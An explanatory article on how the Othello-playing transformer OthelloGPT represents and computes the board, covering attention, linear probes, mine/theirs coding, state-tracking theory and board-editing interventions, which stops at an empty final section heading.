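# How a transformer trained on game transcripts computes the board: evidence from attention and from training

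## Othello, the transcripts and the model

OthelloGPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on game transcripts, which list the moves of each game in order, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. The trained network nearly always continues a game with a legal move. Its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, also hold the board state, meaning whether each square is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it. This finding made OthelloGPT a common test case in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Othello suits this research because a short program can turn any transcript into its board, so researchers can check the network's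 internals against the true board at every move.

### The rules and one opening

Two players, Black and White, share an 8×8 board. Letters A to H name the columns from the left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from the top. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. All discs outflanked by the new disc, in every direction, flip to the player's colour, but these flips do not cause further flips. A player must move if able to outflank at least one disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side has a move, and the side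 with more discs wins. Sixty squares are empty at the start and discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

Black can open with C4, D3, E6 or F5. If Black plays D3, the white disc on D4 is between black discs on D3 and D5 in column D, so it turns black. White can then answer with C3, C5 or E3. If White plays C3, the disc on D4 is between white discs on C3 and E5 on the diagonal, so it turns white again.

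| | To move | D4 | D4, relative to the mover | D5 | D5, relative to the mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |
| After D3 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| After C3 | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |

The transcript of this game so far is "D3, C3". D4 has changed colour twice and appears nowhere in it, nor could it ever, since the centre squares are full from the start. The list does give away which squares hold a disc: the ones it names, plus the central four. It does not give the colours. For those one needs to know which squares lie in line with one another, and what lay on them when each move came. Quite different-looking lists can also lead to the same place. D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 produce identical boards. (Li and colleagues give the possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which fits a board with the four starting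 colours swapped. Only the names of the squares change.)

The columns headed "relative to the mover" use mine/theirs coding, which *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced to the study of OthelloGPT. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belongs to the opponent. Some papers write "yours" for "theirs", or use "current" and "opponent" for the pair. D4 is "theirs" on all three lines of the table although it flips twice, while D5, which is never flipped, alternates. In general, a disc that has just been placed or flipped has the mover's colour, so it is "theirs" to the next player (unless that player has to forfeit the turn). Any other disc keeps its colour, so its label switches when the turn passes.

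Coding discs as "mine" or "theirs" suits a network that has to predict the moves of both sides. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, points out that Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. With mine/theirs coding, one rule covers both players: an empty square is a legal move if a run of "theirs" leads from it to a "mine".

### How a transformer processes a transcript

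Each move enters the network as a token, an item from a fixed vocabulary. Li and colleagues use 60 tokens, one for each playable square; Nanda counts 61, including one for passing. The network replaces each token with a learned list of 512 numbers, its embedding, and GPT-style models like this one also add a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. The embeddings start out random, so the network begins without any information about how the squares are arranged, such as C4 being next to D4.

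Each position in the transcript (each move number) has its own running vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, first through attention heads and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron). According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have written, and it passes information from earlier layers to later ones.

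Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position, compared with the keys at this and earlier positions, decides how much weight each of them gets; the values are what the head then averages. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues' *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with a term M that shuts out later moves,

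$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which makes the weights positive and their sum 1. M is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones.

This example uses invented numbers to show how one head works on the third position of the transcript D3, C3, C4. OthelloGPT's eight heads share a width of 512, so each has keys of length 64. The query at C4 has dot products of 16, 0 and 8 with the keys at D3, C3 and C4. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without the division, softmax would have put 99.97% of the weight on D3. The scores are scaled because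 such concentration makes training harder. The values, shortened here to two numbers each, are (1, 0) for D3, (0, 1) for C3 and (1, 1) for C4. Their weighted average is (0.91, 0.33). A last matrix turns this into 512 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at the third position.

The three weights form one row of the head's attention pattern. The row for the second position would have two entries, and the row for the first would have one, which must equal 1. Different values would have changed the output but not the pattern, so a pattern alone shows which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them.

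The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function and, when active, adds its own fixed vector back in. A neuron can therefore respond to a combination of facts. Nanda found one in layer 5 (counting layers from 0) that seems to fire when three squares along a diagonal are, in order, empty, "theirs" and "mine". This pattern is the shortest case of the outflanking rule for one square in one direction.

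MLPs process each position separately, so information about D3 can affect the network's computation at C4 only through an attention head. This is why attention is worth studying here.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next move. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the move that came next. Nothing in this loss rewards winning. If White picks at random among C3, C5 and E3 after Black's D3, the lowest possible average loss is ln 3, about 1.10, which the model reaches by giving each move a probability of one third.

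### OthelloGPT

The network has 8 layers of 8 heads each and a width of 512. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The four attention matrices in each layer contain about 1.05 million weights. At the usual four neurons per unit of width, each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons and about 2.1 million weights. The eight layers therefore account for about 25.2 million of these parameters, two thirds of them in the MLPs. The input is the first 59 moves of a game, and the targets are moves 2 to 60.

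Li and colleagues trained OthelloGPT on 20 million synthetic games of legal moves played without strategy, and kept about 3.8 million more for validation. They also trained a version on championship games, but "OthelloGPT" here means the one trained on synthetic games unless stated otherwise. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, which are finished games, whereas Nanda describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn. Taken literally, sampling from the leaves would favour moves that leave more ways to continue. The network's output fits Nanda's description better. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the output as uniform over the legal moves, and in the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had nearly equal log-probabilities of around −2 (roughly one in seven), compared with about −11 for illegal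 ones.

The network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time on validation games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data without any game that opens with C5, one of the four first moves in their notation, which removes a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%, which memorised transcripts cannot explain. The top choice is a lenient measure, but Cao and colleagues added up the probability on all illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games, and found that it grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

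### What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations after the network itself is finished. For one square and one layer it computes

$$\hat{y}=\text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at some position and $W$ has three rows of 512 numbers, one row each for "empty", "mine" and "theirs". To fit $W$, one runs the frozen network over many games, records $x$ after each move, and adjusts $W$ until its answers match the true board. Games held back from the fitting then serve as the test. For D4 after D3, C3, the probe is right if the row for "theirs" gives the highest score. All 64 squares together need 192 such rows, each of them a direction in the 512-dimensional space of the residual stream. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*,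 note that the four centre squares stand apart from the rest, since they can never be empty.

It matters that the probe is linear because, in the extreme case Nanda describes, a powerful enough classifier could extract the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. We would then learn nothing about the network from the classifier's success. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it is far less able to do this. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex ones may infer features it does not. But linear probes can also find information the network doesn't use. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Raw accuracy should also be compared with a baseline,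 since always answering "empty" is right for about 53% of squares.

The choice of labels can decide whether a linear probe works. Suppose some direction in the residual stream is positive when D5 is "mine" and negative when it is "theirs". D5 stays black through the opening, but the sign flips with every move because the player to move changes. A probe trained to output the disc's colour would have to map a positive sign to black when Black is to move and to white when White is. This is an exclusive-or of the sign and the player to move, which no weighted sum can compute. That seems to be why Li and colleagues, who labelled discs black and white, got poor results from linear probes. Nanda and colleagues got good results by labelling them "mine" and "theirs" instead.

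### Four questions about the board

Papers on OthelloGPT often describe it as having a "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of the game, defines this as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. The definition is clear but modest, because a network could satisfy it without using the representation at all.

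It helps to separate four questions, using D4 after the moves D3, C3 as an example. The first is whether the fact that D4 is white is present in the activations, which probes address. The second is whether the network uses that fact. To test this, researchers change the activations so that D4 counts as black and see how the predictions change. On the true board, Black may play B3, C4, E6 or F5. If D4 were black, C4 would be illegal and B2 and F6 would be legal, so a network that uses the fact should shift its probabilities accordingly. The third question is how the network computes that D4 is white, given only the tokens D3 and C3. The fourth is why training produced a network that computes it.

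The last two questions are distinct, although "it helps to predict legal moves" sounds like an answer to both. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the role a feature plays in the finished network from the training signal that pushed the weights towards it. That signal is hard to explain for any disc that has no bearing on which moves are legal next, since tracking the disc doesn't help with the immediate prediction. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows a similar distinction from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 separated the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour from its development and its function. Interpretability research has mostly studied mechanism, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how and why mechanisms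 form as the larger gap.

Attention patterns in a finished network are mainly evidence of how the model computes the board, and they reveal almost nothing about why the patterns formed. If no head at C3's position gives any weight to D3, then no information about D3 reaches that position, and any explanation that requires it there is wrong. Heavy weight on D3 proves much less, because the head might copy something unrelated to D4, or something that later layers ignore. To test whether the model uses what the head copies, one has to ablate the head (remove it, or replace its output with an average) and see what the model then gets wrong.

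Evidence from training mainly helps explain why the network learned the board. Weaker evidence comes from following saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, and recording what appears when. This can rule out explanations of how the network works at a given stage. If it already plays legal moves at a checkpoint where it holds no usable board, those moves came from something else. But two things that appear together may have a common cause, or no connection at all. Stronger evidence comes from changing or separating the training signals, for instance by blocking the influence of later predictions on earlier positions, and checking whether the board representation still forms.

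## Which methods of tracking the board a transformer can carry out

OthelloGPT cannot track the game as a person can, by keeping one board in mind and updating it after every move. At earlier positions, a layer's attention heads can read only the output of the layer below, so they cannot use what the same layer or a higher one computed there. Cao and colleagues found that a linear probe classifies 99.40% of squares correctly after layer 5, and that layers 6 and 7 hardly change this (99.48% and 99.43%). The board is therefore more or less complete after layer 5, but at the next move, layer 6 is the first layer that can read it. Layers 0 to 5 must compute the new board without it.

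Recurrent networks don't have this problem, because they keep a hidden state and update it with each move. A transformer can attend to all the earlier moves at every step, but it has only a fixed number of layers to process them. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million chess games, compares the two designs on giving the exact position after every move.

### Why eight layers cannot replay a game

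Suppose the network tried to replay the game anyway, one move per layer. The board after move 1 follows from the first token alone. At position 2, layer 0 can fetch that token and apply the second move. At position 3, layer 1 can fetch the result and apply the third. Continuing like this, layer 7 completes the board after move 9. The board after move 59 would take 58 layers, and more to work out the legal moves. (Nanda and colleagues put the requirement at 60 layers, one for each move of a full game.)

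If each layer applied several moves at once, fitting 58 updates into eight layers would require some layers to handle eight moves. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) considers this kind of chunking and points out that the width it needs grows exponentially with the length of the chunk, unless it exploits some structure in the task. Eight consecutive Othello moves allow up to 60⁸ combinations, about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. Most of them are illegal, but OthelloGPT has only 2,048 neurons per layer.

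A transformer can also get around the limit by writing intermediate results into its output and reading them back as input. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this, and they learned step-by-step solutions that also worked on longer sequences. OthelloGPT cannot write out the board this way because its vocabulary consists of moves.

### Combining moves before applying them

The main idea in Liu and colleagues' paper is a way to avoid replaying the moves one at a time. A network can represent the effect of a stretch of moves before it has computed the state the stretch starts from, and then combine the effects of neighbouring stretches. For four moves a, b, c and d, one layer computes ab and cd at the same time, and the next combines them into abcd. The length of the stretches doubles with each layer, so 59 moves take six layers (log₂ 59 ≈ 5.9).

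Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any system with a finite number of states. For a sequence of length T and a set of states Q, a transformer with depth of order log T, an embedding of order |Q| and an MLP width of order |Q|² is enough. Some tasks need even less depth. One layer can tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, because attention can average over the string and the MLP can convert the average to odd or even. To track a walker on a line with a wall at each end, the network only has to find the last visit to a wall, where the walker's position is known, and add up the steps since. But no fixed depth is enough to track permutations of five objects at every sequence length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and most theorists believe they are different.

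These are proofs that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 such tasks, with sequences of length 100 and the correct state as the label at every step. Some of their results, as the percentage of states predicted correctly by the best of 20 runs:

| Task | States | 1 layer | 4 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |
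|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line of nine places | 9 | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permutations of four objects | 24 | 11.3 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 12.5 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 |
| All permutations of five objects | 120 | 7.9 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.3 |

Seven rounds of doubling are enough to cover 100 steps, but for all permutations of five objects the best seven-layer run reached only 32.8%, and the median eight-layer run reached 37.6%. Training can evidently fail to find a shallow solution that exists, or need nearly twice the depth to find one.

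OthelloGPT also has a harder learning problem in one respect, because its training data never include the board. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case by revealing only part of the state. When the label was only the first entry of each permutation of five objects, a transformer still reached 99.6% accuracy. It did worse when they hid a large share of the labels, though a recurrent network still performed well.

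### What trained networks do with permutations

Liu and colleagues mostly left open which solutions their networks had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated this for permutations of three and five objects. They trained language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, on sequences of 100 rearrangements to predict the order of the objects after each step. They described in advance four possible algorithms and the evidence each should leave.

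If the network replayed the sequence, the share of steps whose result a linear probe can read would rise linearly with depth. If it combined blocks, this share would double with each layer. A fully parallel method would finish every step within a fixed number of layers. The fourth algorithm first computes parity, which is whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Parity is easy to compute because the network only has to count the odd rearrangements, and it rules out half of the possible orders. The network then finds the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

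Li, Guo and Andreas also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, restored the original activations at one layer for all positions up to some point, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the information has already moved to later positions, restoring the earlier ones has no effect. In a network that combines blocks, the stretch of positions that can be restored without effect should grow exponentially with depth.

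One group of models combined blocks directly, and the other computed parity first. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of step-by-step replay or of a fully parallel method. The groups also differed in their attention patterns. In the parity-first models, some early heads attended mostly to odd rearrangements. For three objects, the clearest such head did so at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3.3% for the closest match in a block-combining model. In the block-combining models, the strongest attention links roughly formed a tree whose branches reached further back in higher layers. Li, Guo and Andreas stress that all this evidence is necessary but not sufficient to show that the models use these algorithms, so the networks may be doing something more complicated that produces the same evidence.

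Block-combining models got better at parity and at the full answer together. Parity-first models learned parity over the whole length of the sequence before they learned the full answer, and they usually did worse on longer sequences afterwards. Model size had little influence on which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whereas Pythia models tended to combine blocks if they had already been trained on text and to use parity if they had not. In some cases, the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas also produced parity-first models by training on parity first, and block-combining models by first training newly initialised models to predict the next item in documents with a simple topic structure. Starting with short sequences had no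 clear effect.

This is a reason for caution about OthelloGPT. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, studied the weights released with the original OthelloGPT paper, which come from one training run. Another run on the same games might have learned a different method.

### Why Othello is harder

A permutation moves objects between positions in the same way regardless of their current order. Any sequence of rearrangements of five objects, however long, has the same effect as one of 120 permutations, so a network can store the combined effect of the sequence in very little space.

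The effect of an Othello move depends on the board. After the moves D3 and C3, Black's F5 flips only E5. After D3 and E3, it also flips E4, because White's E3 has turned E4 white and E4 lies between Black's discs on D3 and F5. The token F5 is the same in both games. To summarise a block of moves without knowledge of the starting board, a network would have to store the outcome for each possible starting board.

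Liu and colleagues' theorem covers Othello because the game has a finite number of boards. But the width it calls for grows with that number, which could be as high as 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 7 × 10²⁹. Far fewer boards can occur in play, but OthelloGPT's residual stream has only 512 numbers. If the network combines blocks, it must use a much shorter summary of what they do, and a good one may not exist.

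Some parts of tracking the board are easier than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by the kind of update they involve. From easiest to hardest, the kinds are values that never change once written, values that a later write replaces, values that change by a calculation on themselves, and swaps between variables. Whether a square is empty belongs to the easiest kind, since discs never leave the board. A disc's colour would belong to the second kind if the network already had a list of which discs each move flipped, because only the last flip would count. Producing that list is the hard part. The paper's transformers failed to learn the hardest kind even at the lengths they were trained on, but Liu and colleagues' 13-layer networks managed such a task at length 100, so the result depends on the set-up. The theoretical limits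 in this literature mostly concern sequences of unlimited length, whereas Othello games end by move 60.

### Four candidate methods

The second kind of update suggests one method for Othello. For each square, the network finds the last move in the transcript that placed or flipped a disc there. The disc belongs to whoever made that move. If neither player has passed since, it is "theirs" when the number of moves since then is even and "mine" when it is odd. Liu and colleagues saw a similar lookup in networks trained on the walker task, where some heads attended to the last visit to a wall and not to anything before it.

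In Othello, however, the last flip comes at different moves for different squares, and an attention head has only one set of weights at each position. One head could track many squares if each move counted for less than half as much as the move after it, because the last flip would then outweigh all earlier ones combined. But a flip ten moves back would have less than a thousandth of the weight of the latest one. The method also requires knowing which squares each earlier move flipped, which depends on the board at the time. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can read the latest move's flips fairly well by layer 3, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed flips and false alarms) of about 95%. That would leave several layers for looking up the flips, but it doesn't explain how the network found them.

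A second method accepts that the earlier boards are unfinished. *othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post, suggests that OthelloGPT might work out the board inductively, layer by layer. One way to do this is to start from a rough board at every position, for example by giving each disc the colour of the player who placed it. Each layer then fetches the rough board from the previous position and applies the current move:

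$$B_t^{(l)} = F\!\left(B_{t-1}^{(l-1)},\, m_t\right)$$

Here $B_t^{(l)}$ is the board at position $t$ after layer $l$, $m_t$ is the move and $F$ is the rule for flipping discs. This method is the same as the earlier replay, except that every position starts with a guess. Only the first nine boards are certain to be correct after layer 7, but later ones can become correct much sooner if errors disappear faster than they spread. An error disappears when a later move recolours the disc, and it spreads when it causes the next layer to flip the wrong discs. A circuit that copies each square's previous colour from an earlier position would suit this method.

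The errors of one small model fit the idea. *othello gpt 0* (2025), an earlier post on the same blog, describes an 8-layer network for a 6×6 board. The network's top choice was always legal in the first 11 moves, and its error rate peaked at 1.4%, at move 27. The post suggests that the board representation becomes less accurate during the game. Strict replay would have failed much earlier and much more often. But the other methods could also produce more errors late in the game.

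The third method combines blocks, using an approximate summary instead of the enormous table. Six rounds of doubling end at layer 5, where Cao and colleagues' probe accuracy levels off. This is weak evidence, since accuracy would also level off there under any other method that leaves the last two layers for computing legal moves.

The fourth method uses many local rules, each covering a few squares. For instance, if a player has just played F5, E4 is occupied and the same player has a disc on D3, then E4 must now belong to that player. This holds whatever colour E4 had before, so the rule gives the right answer in both of the games above. To apply it exactly, the network needs the current colour of D3. It could instead use who placed the disc there, which is easier to find but gives the wrong colour if the disc has since flipped. Other rules would then have to correct the error. *exploring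 how othellogpt computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, defines similar rules, each of which holds when a certain number of "mine" discs have to flip in one direction before the line reaches an opponent's disc. Whether local rules could work is a separate question from the evidence that OthelloGPT's neurons implement them.

The methods lead to different expectations:

| Method | Attention patterns | Accuracy by layer and move number | Course of training |
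|---|---|---|---|
| Last flip | Sharp weight on single earlier moves, or weights that fall steeply with distance | A jump once the flips are available; most errors on discs that last flipped long ago | Flips become readable before the board does |
| Approximate board | Weight on the one or two preceding positions, in layer after layer | A small gain in every layer; early moves settle in lower layers | Accuracy spreads from early moves to late ones |
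| Blocks of moves | Layers 0 to 5 look back 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions | Boards are right up to move 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 after those layers | The network masters longer and longer stretches, perhaps in visible steps |
| Local rules | Broad weight over many earlier moves | Single squares can swing between right and wrong across layers; errors cluster in rare arrangements | Many small gains, with common arrangements first |

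A network can mix these methods. The layers that improve an approximate board could use local rules to do so, and the parity-first models show that training can combine a shortcut with a more systematic procedure. The network may not always need a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and that this becomes more common towards the end of the game. The third method's doubling distances are probably the most distinctive predictions in the table, since gradual improvement is compatible with both the second and fourth methods.

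### Whether a compact algorithm fits at all

Participants in an online discussion of OthelloGPT's internals disagreed about whether the network could have learned anything neater than local rules. One of them had tried, though not very hard, to think of a systematic calculation to program into the weights by hand, and had not come up with much. The obvious design, a single component that decides which discs each move flips, fails because the component would need its own earlier outputs as inputs, and the order of computation rules that out. The network can therefore use only partly computed information from earlier positions, such as guesses that are probably right. It could instead finish the top half of the board before the bottom half, but that would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half.

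The same participant doubted that general rules would save much. A rule such as "a run of opposing discs between two of one's own" applies anywhere on the board, but the network has to check every place in a single pass, so it needs many copies of the rule. On this view, OthelloGPT may already be close to the best its architecture allows.

Another participant questioned the contrast between rules and algorithms. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also looks like a mass of small, unrelated operations, but complexity theorists count a family of such circuits as an algorithm if a short program can generate them all. By that standard, OthelloGPT's rules would amount to a compact algorithm if they were copies of a few templates, shifted and rotated across the board, but not if the network had learned each rule separately, with its own exceptions. This seems the better way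 to frame the question, because researchers can check it by comparing the rules for different squares.

A third suggestion was to train a thinner network on a smaller but more varied set of games. OthelloGPT is wide and shallow, with plenty of room for separate rules, and these changes might force a network to learn something more general. It would still need enough layers, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest it could need more than the theoretical minimum.

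## Whether the board is represented and used

The methods described so far all assume that OthelloGPT computes a board and then uses it to find legal moves. Probes provide evidence that it computes a board, and interventions that change the board inside the running network provide evidence that it uses one. Both kinds of evidence are strong for the middle layers. The evidence is less clear for the last two layers and for endgames, where the network sometimes seems to find the legal moves before it has a correct board.

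### What the probes found

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, compared with 27 to 29% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. They then trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, and the error fell to 1.7% after layer 6. Nonlinear probes still got about 26% wrong on the random network, so the probes' extra power could not by itself explain the low error. They concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

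Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. With mine/theirs coding, a linear probe did even better than the nonlinear probes had done. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a new network of the same size and compared the two codings directly. The table gives their linear results next to Li and colleagues' nonlinear ones, as the percentage of squares classified correctly:

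| After layer | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 75.7 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 75.7 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 96.6 | 75.7 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 97.6 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 75.4 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 98.3 | 74.9 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 99.5 |

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes, on the original network, rose from 90.9% to 99.6%. Two separately trained networks therefore give almost the same curve.

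These percentages include many easy squares. A probe that only has to tell empty squares from occupied ones is right 76.8% of the time before layer 0 and 98.9% of the time after layer 0's attention heads have run, so nearly all the remaining errors must be about the colour of discs. If a little over half the squares are occupied, the overall accuracy of 90.8% after layer 0 means that the probe identifies the colour of roughly 83% of discs correctly, and the 99.5% in later layers means about 99%.

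### How much the move list gives away

A probe can also score well by picking up information that is obvious from the transcript. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the board one can guess without working out any flips, by training classifiers on simple descriptions of the transcript, without access to the network's activations. Given only the move number and the square, the classifiers were right 62% of the time. (Nanda and colleagues had got 61.8% by always guessing the most common state of each square at each move.) Adding the squares played in the last four moves raised the classifiers' accuracy to 66%.

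The strongest baseline also includes who played on each square and how long ago. This information describes the board as if no disc ever flipped, and it gives 80% accuracy in black/white coding and 81% in mine/theirs coding. After the moves D3 and C3, this board is correct on every square, since D4 has flipped twice and is white again. Over whole games it is much less reliable, and the classifiers got only about 65% of the discs right.

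Garg then asked what share of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score each probe closes:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{baseline accuracy}}{1-\text{baseline accuracy}}$$

| Probe on OthelloGPT | Accuracy | Baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

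The linear black/white probes did worse than a board computed without flips, so their scores are not evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs result is almost unaffected.

The 45% for nonlinear probes is probably too low. Garg trained his probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, and they fell well short of Li and colleagues' 98.3% accuracy, which would close about nine tenths of the gap against the same baseline. The activations contain the information about flips under either coding, and mine/theirs coding lets a linear probe read it.

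Garg points out, however, that a baseline that guessed flips by rough rules would score higher, which would reduce the probes' advantage. This matters most for layer 0, where the probes' 90.8% closes only about half of the gap and a rough rule might do as well. It matters less from layer 4 onwards, where a rule would have to get the colour right for 98 or 99 discs in 100 to match the probes.

### Structure shared between squares

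A linear probe learns its 192 directions separately, so nothing in it relates D4 to D5. Lee and colleagues tested whether these directions share parts. Their tensor product probe learns a vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers for each square and a vector $f_c$ of two numbers for each label. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\ell_{s,c}=r_s^{\top}B(x)\,f_c$$

where $B(x)$ is a 52×2 matrix computed linearly from the residual stream $x$. Two numbers per label are enough because one can separate empty from occupied and the other "mine" from "theirs".

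This probe reaches 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, 57.5% of the linear probe's 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to the same size with a general method that ignores the division into squares and labels, its accuracy fell to 85%. So the directions share structure that follows this division.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to its actual neighbours. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Lee and colleagues also replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, so that the probe could learn only from which boards occur in play. Distance then explained 24% of the variation, so some of the pattern comes from the games themselves. The rest seems to come from OthelloGPT.

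Shared structure would help a network that applied the same flipping rule everywhere on the board. But Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself computes with tensor products, and the fact that a probe can be factored this way is not evidence that the network's rules can be factored too.

### Traces of illegal moves

To recognise a legal move, the network has to combine the move with the state of the board. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this by replacing one move in a game with an illegal one and probing the residual stream after layer 5 at that position. A linear probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe sorted moves into four classes: legal moves, moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that outflank nothing, and moves that only the opponent could legally make. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 25% for guessing.

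Some of this classification requires no knowledge of the colours. A move to an occupied square can be recognised because it repeats an earlier token, although the probe did worst on this class. Telling a legal move from one that only the opponent could make requires the colours, so the four-way result is better evidence that the network has combined the colours with the move. But OthelloGPT never saw an illegal move in training, so the probes may partly detect that the input is unfamiliar. Cao and colleagues leave testing whether changing these directions changes the network's predictions to future work.

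### Editing the board

Li and colleagues took a game in progress, chose a disc and adjusted the residual stream at the last position until their nonlinear probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They repeated this after every layer from 3 to 7. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N highest-scoring moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

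For D4 in the earlier example, the network would have to drop C4, add B2 and F6, and keep the other three moves. An edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce exactly this set of moves.

Nanda and colleagues simplified the procedure. They took the probe's direction for the desired label, multiplied it by a constant and added it to the residual stream at each layer. The table lists the average number of errors per test case, first for Li and colleagues' edits and then for Nanda and colleagues':

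| Edit | With the edit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc (nonlinear probe), boards that can occur in play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc (nonlinear probe), boards that cannot occur | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc (linear direction) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc (linear direction) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 (linear direction) | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction for a disc that has just flipped | 0.49 | 1.69 |

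Because the test compares N predictions with N legal moves, there is one legal move missed for every illegal move predicted. Errors therefore come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 errors means that at least 94% of the cases had none.

The impossible boards are an especially good test because no game can reach them, so the network cannot have memorised which moves follow. It must compute the moves from the states of the squares. Li and colleagues also flipped each square in turn and recorded how much this changed the probability of the network's top-ranked move. In almost all cases, the squares with the largest effect were the ones that made the move legal.

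Other researchers have repeated the result. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect edits with recreated linear probes. Lee and colleagues got close to zero errors with both linear and tensor product probes, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tuned the strength of the edits separately for each test case, which makes success easier.

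### Where edits fail

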